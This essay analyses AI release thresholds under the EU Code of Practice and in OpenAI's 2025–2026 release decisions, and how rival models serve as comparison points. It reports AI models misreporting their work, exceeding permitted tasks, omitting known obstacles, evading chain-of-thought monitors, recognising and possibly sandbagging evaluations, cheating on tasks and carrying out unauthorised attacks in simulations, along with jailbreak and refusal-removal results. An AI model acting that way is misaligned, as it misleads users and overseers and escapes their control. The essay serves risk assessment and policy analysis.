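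The Code doesn't set a value for ε or a minimum number of benchmarks. It requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model, which has the opposite effect to ε. A developer might need almost no extra margin if it knows its reference model well, but might have to show that its new model scores well below the reference if it knows little. The developer judges how far below the new model must score.

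The last condition covers differences that benchmarks may miss. The developer must not know of any difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee would materially increase the risk. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. A weaker classifier would count against the new model here, even if capability scores didn't reflect it. Samwald and colleagues specify that such comparisons involve a single version of each model, so a version with fewer safeguards for selected customers would need its own comparison.

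Capabilities could drift upward without a full assessment if a developer uses each new model as the reference for the next. If each of five successive models were one point more capable than the last, the fifth would be five points above the only model that was fully assessed. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring a recent reference model to have completed the "full" assessment, which a model that skipped parts of it arguably hasn't. But it doesn't expressly forbid such chains.

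### Two worked comparisons

Suppose that Heron, the invented model from earlier, has passed its full assessment and is on the market. Its developer now trains a smaller successor called Wren and gets these results:

| Benchmark | Risk | Heron (reference) | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Biological | 62% | 55% |
| Laboratory protocols, 500 questions | Biological | 48.0% | 48.4% |
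| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Cyber | 40% | 46% |

Wren correctly answered two more of the 500 laboratory protocol questions than Heron, a difference the developer can reasonably treat as negligible. If Wren also has the same safeguards and tools as Heron, and creates no new biological scenario, it can count as similarly safe for biological risk.

The six-point increase on the hacking benchmark is much harder to dismiss. Unless the developer can show that it makes no material difference to the risk, independent evaluators will have to test Wren's hacking abilities. The table doesn't cover loss of control or manipulation, which need their own comparisons.

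Now suppose that Heron is the new model and has no assessed predecessor. A rival developer sells access to a closed model called Osprey and has published a system card, a document describing the model and its test results. According to the card, Osprey scored 70% on the virology benchmark. Heron scored 62%. The card also briefly describes Osprey's classifiers.

Heron seems comfortably safer on scores alone, but the comparison probably fails regardless of the scores. Heron's developer doesn't have Osprey's parameters and may not know its architecture. It could pay for access to Osprey and run the benchmark, which would at least test both models in the same harness, but it couldn't switch off Osprey's safeguards to see what the model can do without them. It also can't list the relevant differences between the two models when it has seen the inside of only one. The safety margin has to grow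 with missing information, so not knowing these differences wouldn't help the developer.

The rival could share the parameters and the necessary documents under a confidentiality agreement, but it's hard to see why it would.

The test therefore mostly compares a new model with the developer's own earlier models, although its wording also allows comparison with other developers' models. This limit is sensible because a developer seeking lighter requirements has an incentive to interpret a rival's sparse documentation generously.

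Sparse public evidence is more useful for justifying extra caution. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because their models might have crossed a biological risk threshold. Under the template, a developer whose model performs similarly on biological benchmarks presumes that the model has crossed the threshold, unless later evidence indicates otherwise. This presumption requires much less information about rivals, and if the comparison is wrong, the likely result is unnecessary safeguards.

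### Which duties the finding relaxes

The main relief is that the developer doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation before release. After release, it also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The remaining relief concerns reports.

| Duty | Effect of the finding | What the developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
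| Independent external evaluation | Lifted for the risk in question | Run its own evaluations and justify the absence of outsiders |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Lifted for the risk in question | Monitor the model in other ways, such as through user feedback |
| Six-monthly report updates for its most capable models | Lifted if the finding covers every risk identified | Update the report if anything materially undermines the safety case |
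| Published summary of the model report | Lifted | Give the AI Office the full report |
| Published summary of the safety framework | Lifted if all the developer's models qualify | Give the AI Office the full framework |

The Code isn't clear about whether a developer must publish a model summary when its model is similarly safe for only some risks. Wren is similarly safe for biology but not for hacking, and the exemption refers to a model that is similarly safe or safer without distinguishing between risks. On a cautious reading, Wren's developer must still publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Otherwise, a finding about biology would excuse the developer from informing the public about hacking.

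It is also unclear how far the developer can cut back its own testing. METR's template allows "lighter-touch evaluations" that confirm the model is still within established bounds. The Code does not expressly exempt the developer from internal evaluations, which include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But it refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment for these models, and its general principles call for scrutiny in proportion to risk and for not duplicating assessments that are still appropriate. It therefore seems that the developer can reduce its internal testing, but not replace all of it with a few quick benchmarks.

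Even with a good comparison, the developer may release the new model only if it determines that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The comparison helps to show this, because the reference model's risks were supposed to be acceptable too. But a model identical to the reference model could pose more risk if it had far more users, or if attackers had since learned how to get around its safeguards. The developer must still maintain appropriate safeguards, report serious incidents, and explain to the AI Office how both the reference model and the new one meet their conditions.

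If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer's model can stay on the market during that time only if its risks remain acceptable. A serious incident involving the reference model could require the developer to update its model report sooner, because the Code treats incidents with similar models as possible grounds for an update.

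A separate exemption in the Code depends much more directly on rivals. A developer doesn't have to follow the chapter's commitment to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what anyone can download. This open-weight model needn't be a safe reference model, so a release by a careless company could remove the security duty for every weaker model. The Code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse in every dangerous subject. The second reading is safer, because a generally mediocre model may still be unusually good at hacking.

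### Guidance and use so far

The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, don't discuss the reference-model test. They confirm that the Commission can enforce the obligations with fines from 2 August 2026, and that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be well suited to deciding what counts as a negligible error or sufficient visibility.

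No signatory is publicly known to have used the test. This is weak evidence that none has, because signatories send their justification to the AI Office, and passing the test can remove the need to publish a summary.

### Less repeated testing, at some cost

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, uses Anthropic's three sizes of model to explain the purpose of the relief. In the example, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If it can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them and can spend most of its effort on Opus.

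Comparison with a reference model makes good use of limited expertise. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and it anticipates that some developers will fail to find qualified outside evaluators. If those evaluators had to test a weaker version of a model they had just examined, they would have less time for models that might produce unexpected results. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, although they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

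The argument is weaker for a new generation of model that merely gets the same scores. METR cautions that benchmark scores don't correspond clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm. Two models could get the same biology questions right even if only one could help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. A benchmark also becomes uninformative near its maximum score, because even a much more capable model can't score much higher.

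Low scores help the developer in this test, so it can benefit from some testing mistakes. The new model can look safer than it is if elicitation is poor or if the model recognises that it is being evaluated. Campos expects that models' awareness of their situation could drastically undermine the value of evaluations in the coming years. The Code requires testers to minimise this problem, but the developer's own staff would judge whether the testers had succeeded.

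The condition about other differences is supposed to catch what the benchmarks miss, but it covers only what the developer knows or could reasonably foresee. Independent evaluators are useful partly because they look for things the developer hasn't thought of, yet a successful finding removes the requirement to use them. I would trust the relief for a smaller model trained alongside a fully tested one, and much less for a model with a new training method or new ways of acting on the world.

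The AI Office could still catch a bad comparison. It receives the model report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. But it may not have enough staff to examine them closely. When the Code came out, its drafters supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

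## Have comparisons with rivals decided actual releases?

A rival's result was rarely the main reason for the best-documented release decisions of 2025 and 2026. The clearest case where one mattered was in August 2025, when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models partly because other open-weight models were already about as capable in biology. In 2026, OpenAI mostly compared its new models with its own earlier ones or with fixed capability levels.

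A comparison decides a release only if a different result would have changed the outcome. Companies rarely say what they would have done in that case, so outsiders usually have to infer it from the rest of the company's reasoning.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and focused its worst-case testing on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, so testing only the released version would have missed much of the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained a near-final version to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI kept the modified versions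 private.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the tests were meant to answer. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is an absolute threshold. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, which is a peer comparison because the answer depends on what other developers have already released.

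On the absolute threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either area. Part of the evidence was indirect. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so if the modified gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was below High too:

capability of modified gpt-oss ≤ capability of o3 < High

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests to estimate what attackers might get from the normal version by jailbreaking it or splitting up a harmful request. This step didn't involve a rival's model. The inference is only as reliable as the tests, though, and the researchers describe most of their tests as harmless proxies for the difficult steps an attacker would face.

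The peer comparison used three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. It finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released, so the results of those tests don't include either model.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
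|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to look up) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems in unpublished protocols) | Worse | Significantly better |
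| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The modified model outscored human experts on the Gryphon questions (expert baseline about 20%) but scored below them at finding errors in protocols (expert baseline 54%).

For cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, because even the most capable models then available were well below the High threshold. Every version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3. On simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into a complete attack, all the models scored 0% unless they were given hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points. OpenAI therefore based the cybersecurity part of its decision on the absolute threshold and on a comparison with o3, its own earlier model.

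OpenAI reported that, on most of the biology evaluations, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. That comparison used unmodified models, and gpt-oss had no web browsing. The worst-case comparison is less reassuring, because after extra training gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the group.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rivals the same training, so some or all of that lead may come from unequal effort. They expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still outscored it was probably more capable. But when gpt-oss scored higher, as it generally did after the extra training, the comparison couldn't show how much of its lead would remain if the set-ups were equal.

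OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. In effect, it set a threshold near the level of the best existing open-weight model, plus a margin for which it published no figure. A margin of zero on every test would have been too strict to allow the release, because even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals on TroubleshootingBench.

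Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to" OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They explain that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much harm the model would add beyond what existing technology already allows, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The comparison with rivals' models therefore had some influence, but it probably mattered less than the finding that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High capability threshold.

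If the modified model had reached High, the rivals' results would have been a poor argument for releasing it. OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards requires it to stay more protective than the rival, which is hard when users can remove the model's safeguards. If gpt-oss had been below High but far ahead of every other open-weight model, the comparison might have delayed a release that the absolute threshold allowed. OpenAI hasn't explained what it would have done.

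The researchers were wary of relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open-weight releases could raise the frontier to High or Critical without any single release making a clear jump. They wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI next faced an open question of this kind with closed models, where it could control access and add safeguards after release. In September 2026, it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that Astra exploited recently disclosed software flaws at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. But Critical is an absolute threshold, so Astra would have needed the stronger safeguards regardless of Sol's score.

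Comparison with the earlier model, Sol, mattered more in judging Astra's behaviour than comparison with rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about coding work and misbehaves in realistic work settings. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

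However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. A new model can therefore be better than its predecessor on average but worse on a very important test.

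OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

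These accounts clearly describe a regression from GPT-6 Astra, but it is less clear that OpenAI used that model's results as the release threshold. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work. The bar could be a fixed standard that GPT-6 Astra had met, or it could be GPT-6 Astra's own results. OpenAI later said there had not been enough time for the new model to meet company standards, which fits both readings.

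OpenAI doesn't seem to treat every regression as a reason to hold a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, but OpenAI released it. The regressions in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been larger, or OpenAI may have become stricter after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Neither explanation requires a rule that a new model must be at least as good as the last one on every test.

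Such a rule would also be hard to apply. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and described a trade-off between reducing laziness and staying within scope. A model that gives up early has fewer chances to exceed its permissions. GPT-6 Astra's better record on scope might therefore be partly due to its giving up more often. If so, requiring its successor to match that record would also discourage a useful improvement.

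None of the published explanations for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra mentions a rival's result. If OpenAI had based its release threshold on the worst model on the market, it might have had an argument for releasing Astra, but there is no sign that it tried to make one.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the main findings of the system card, many of which are comparisons with GPT-6 Astra. This was a harder test than a comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had withheld and which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and scope.

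Both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that resembled long pieces of work done with tools. The exceptions were not trivial:

- Both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- OpenAI saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. By thezvi's account, this only partly solved the problem.
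- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness.
- In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

Failing to mention obstacles is a problem of honesty towards users, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite this problem, which is further evidence that it does not apply a strict rule against regressions. The two decisions presumably differed because of how serious the failures were and how far other safeguards could contain them, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published a cut-off.

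The increase in evaluation awareness weakens the main comparison. Suppose two models misbehave only when they don't recognise a test. The older one recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 2% of all of them, which is 4% of those it doesn't recognise. The newer one recognises three quarters and also misbehaves in 2% overall, which is 8% of those it doesn't recognise. Their scores would be identical, even though the newer model misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't recognise a test.

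thezvi makes a related objection. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. This is persuasive where models are also gaining new powers. A rate of misbehaviour that was tolerable in a coding assistant may not be tolerable in a model that can break into well-defended systems.

OpenAI's fixed capability thresholds still determined much of how it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. The company applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

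The biology results were mixed, which complicates even that assessment. On OpenAI's own tests, high-level biological performance fell slightly, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found both improvements and declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, but the results could differ for more ordinary reasons, such as the tests covering different skills.

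### Where rivals' models do appear

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with a rival much more openly when advertising it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also claims that Astra's pass rate on a set of legal assignments is more than double Fable's.

Those figures would need a lot of work before they could support a release threshold. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's Agents' Last Exam result covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. OpenAI also ran the two models at different reasoning settings. The comparison may be good enough for a customer choosing a product, but the scores measure usefulness and don't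 measure whether either model is honest or resists misuse.

Outside testers also compared the new model with others. According to thezvi, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for hacking, and the research group Epoch AI found it about level with Fable 5.2 on its index of general capabilities. OpenAI seems to have had little need for such rankings when classifying the model. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations used to assess the High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments".

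The most direct comparison of safety across companies covered models that were already public, so it could only influence later decisions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI published results on jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming (covertly pursuing goals of the model's own) and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. It pointed to substantial improvements in GPT-5, which it had since launched, but those improvements don't show that OpenAI had adopted any of Anthropic's scores as a standard.

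Anthropic's published reasoning gives little evidence that it releases models because rivals' models are worse. The main claims about misalignment in its August 2026 Risk Report don't depend on comparisons with rivals, though those claims cover only one type of threat. Comparisons elsewhere, such as a system card table showing that Claude misbehaves less than competing models, would be useful to customers and researchers but wouldn't by themselves show that Anthropic relied on them to approve a release.

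Developers are more likely to make a peer argument about models with restricted access. ITPro reported that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. A developer in that position could argue for wider access once a rival sells similar hacking capabilities to more people. OpenAI instead tightened access to the more permissive versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the model was not its first at the Critical level. It planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals at launch only for a small group that it had approved separately.

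### How often each kind of result mattered

The five OpenAI decisions with the clearest public explanations compare as follows.

| Decision | Absolute threshold | OpenAI's earlier models | Rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, released August 2025 | Below High; probably decisive | o3 helped to show that it was below High | Contributed, for biology only |
| GPT-5.6, previewed June 2026 and released July | High for biology and cyber; shaped the safeguards | A regression on user intent did not stop the release | No known role |
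| GPT-6 Astra, released September 2026 | Critical for cyber; shaped the safeguards | Better overall on OpenAI's alignment tests | No known role |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld September 2026 | Possibly the unpublished "bar" | Worse on honesty and scope; probably important | No known role |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, released November 2026 | Critical for cyber, High in two other areas; shaped the safeguards | Similar on most alignment tests; probably important | Product claims and outside rankings; no known role in the decision |

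Another developer's result contributed to one of the five release decisions and isn't known to have settled any. Absolute thresholds shaped four of them, either by allowing the release or by determining which safeguards it needed. Results from earlier models probably mattered most for GPT-6.1 Astra, and they were also a large part of the case for GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour.

Five decisions by one company are too few to give a reliable rate for the industry. But the pattern makes practical sense. OpenAI has fixed levels for dangerous capabilities but no comparable public scale for honesty or staying within scope, so an earlier model is the most convenient standard for those. A developer releasing an open-weight model can hardly avoid asking what attackers can already download.

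Some releases were limited for other immediate reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company began with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch.

### What outsiders cannot see

The decisions that would reveal most about a release threshold are often the hardest to examine. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page covers how deployed models perform in evaluations, but a model kept inside the company may never get a full system card. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra largely from a short statement and press reports. The accounts by Rai, ITPro and Mint give no scores showing how far it fell behind GPT-6 Astra or how much better it needed to be for release.

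OpenAI revised the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, six days after release. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which evaluations it had constructed after training, and how a test that tempted the model to misbehave related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The corrections are welcome, but people who read the card on the day of release had less information to judge the comparison with Sol.

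Private discussion of rivals is even harder to detect. OpenAI's routine reviews take rivals' models into account, so those models could have influenced any of these decisions without appearing in the published explanation. Commercial pressure could also have influenced them without being mentioned. OpenAI evidently watches Claude Fable 5.2 closely as a product, but that is not evidence that OpenAI lowered a safety standard to compete with it.

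Companies also have some reason not to present a decision as a response to rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks require extra disclosure or approval for some arguments based on marginal risk. A company that can justify a release in absolute terms avoids those steps, even if a rival's release made its leaders more comfortable with the risk. Developers may therefore consider comparisons with rivals in private more often than the few public examples suggest.

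## Which models belong in the comparison set?

A developer has to know what it wants to learn before it can choose which models to include. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, which suited its question about what attackers could already download. Those models would have been a poor guide to how well a developer can protect a model.

### What the set is for

The comparison set for a marginal-risk claim contains the models a malicious user could obtain now, while the set for a minimum safety standard contains models that show what level of safety is achievable, whether or not attackers can obtain them.

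In the Heron example, the rivals had failure rates of 2%, 5% and 9%. Suppose the public can use the 2% model through its developer's own service, and the 9% model is open-weight. The 9% model matters most for a marginal-risk claim, because an attacker will use whichever model gives help most easily. Using it as the minimum safety standard too would treat a rival's carelessness as good practice. The 2% model matters most for that standard, because it shows that a developer can offer such a model to the public and still deny usable help on 98% of disguised requests.

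Companies already differ on what counts as available. In its 2025 survey, the Frontier Model Forum found that Microsoft compared its models with current tools and information, including open-weight models, while Meta also counted other frontier models. Google allowed itself to adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones, but only if the available models hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe harm. This condition is sensible, because a model that attackers already use to cause harm is a poor reason to release another like it. But the condition is easy to meet when the available model is new, because nobody has had time to trace its harms.

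### Announced, restricted or released

A model's availability can change within weeks. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave only selected security partners access. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms. Moonshot AI instead released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

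| Status of the rival's model | Marginal-risk claim | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Announced only | Leave out | Leave out until outsiders can test it |
| Restricted to approved users | Leave out, unless attackers could plausibly gain access | Include if there are results for its safeguards |
| Open to the public through a hosted service | Include, with its safeguards on | Include |
| Downloadable | Include, with its safeguards removed | Useful mainly for other open-weight releases |

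Under these rules, GLM-5.3 would have entered a marginal-risk set at the end of August. A developer deciding on its own release in mid-August could not have relied on everyone having the model two weeks later, because Z.ai was using that time to test and strengthen its controls and could have extended the delay if the tests had gone badly.

### How long a restricted capability stays out

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it for defensive work instead of releasing it commercially. While no other model had its hacking abilities, this restriction meant that nobody could argue attackers already had them.

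Anthropic's researchers think the ability to build complete exploits without human help is no longer out of attackers' reach. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at this. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in one test on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If that result is representative, the capability stayed out of attackers' reach for less than five months.

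Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so other measurements of the lag are useful. Epoch AI has estimated the lag for general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, and so does Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, combines 17 benchmarks of various kinds.

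| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Individual hacking skills | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
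| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Which models belong in the comparison set depends partly on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If it had needed the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months.

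The comparison also depends on the kind of task. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a real intruder has to do. A developer arguing that attackers already have an equivalent model therefore shouldn't rely on the short tasks alone.

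Estimates of the gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones have errors in both directions. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because leading companies don't always release their best models. Only the second problem is harmless for a marginal-risk claim, since attackers can't use unreleased models either. Other factors could exaggerate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and the outside companies that host such models for testers may run them badly.

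If the lag for hacking is four to seven months, a hacking capability that a developer restricts on 1 January would reach downloadable models between early May and early August and remain available after that. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the period of protection seems to have shortened.

The range is a poor guide to any particular breakthrough, though. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came almost level with Mythos Preview on the Chrome test, but Barry's estimate places it with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. A developer would need more than one close result to support a claim that hacking at the level of Mythos Preview is now available to anyone.

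### With safeguards or without

For a marginal-risk claim, testers should compare models in the form an attacker would use. They should leave a hosted model's safeguards on and try to bypass them, but remove those of an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. A failure rate measured on GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it would therefore understate what attackers can get from the model.

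Setting a minimum standard for safeguards requires testing both models as their developers deploy them. If Heron's testers left its classifiers on but switched off a rival's, Heron would look better even if its classifiers were weak. Testing both models with safeguards off is useful for comparing capabilities, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. This is particularly useful if the developer plans to publish the weights or worries that they could be stolen, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

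Cost also affects what attackers can use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the two Claude models it resembled. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. If Heron could do the same for $10, it would add risk even with no new skills, because many more people could afford to try.

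### Similar capability or any capability

A much weaker model can have an excellent failure rate simply because it can do little. The rate in the Heron example is a product of two numbers:

failure rate = share of harmful requests answered × share of those answers that are usable

If Heron answers 5% of the requests and 80% of those answers are usable, its failure rate is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. A small model with no safeguards might answer every request but give usable help in only 1% of its answers, for a failure rate of 1%. If the threshold were the lowest failure rate among rival models, the small model would set it and Heron would fail.

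A model that lacks hacking skill can look safe on a hacking test. In an Anthropic test described by Kumari, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. GLM-5.2's zero almost certainly reflects a lack of skill, because AISI found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the 13 hacking scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, and it completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The ten it didn't complete are therefore not evidence that its safeguards work.

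The set for a minimum standard should therefore exclude models much less capable than the new one in the dangerous subject, but it can include more capable ones. If a more capable rival model has a failure rate of 2%, the developer of a less capable model has little excuse for 4%. If a less capable model has to stay in the set, testers can compare the share of requests each model answers and ignore how usable the answers are.

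A general capability score can help screen candidate models, but only roughly. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores about 152 and GPT-5.5 about 158, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. A test in the relevant subject, run with safeguards off, would be a better screen.

Including weak models in the comparison set doesn't distort a marginal-risk claim, because they can't support it. An attacker who can choose among ten models will use the most helpful one, so the other nine don't matter.

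### Best, median or worst

Each purpose also suggests a way to summarize the peers' results. A marginal-risk claim depends on the most dangerous model available, so it uses the worst peer's result. A minimum standard uses the best peer's result if it is meant to be demanding, or the median if it is meant to reflect ordinary practice. Chance affects every measured rate, and it affects each of these summaries differently.

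Suppose Heron and three peers all have a true failure rate of 4%, and a tester measures each with 1,000 requests. Each measurement will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points, independently of the others. If the models are ranked from lowest measured rate to highest, Heron is equally likely to land in any of the four places. Ignoring ties, it beats the best peer only if it ranks first, which has a 25% chance. It has a 50% chance of beating the median peer, by ranking first or second, and a 75% chance of beating the worst peer, by ranking anywhere but last.

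If a new model and its n peers are equally safe, the new model has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring better than the best peer and an n/(n + 1) chance of scoring better than the worst.

| Heron must beat | Three equal peers | Nine equal peers |
|---|---|---|
| Best measured peer | 25% | 10% |
| Median measured peer | 50% | 50% |
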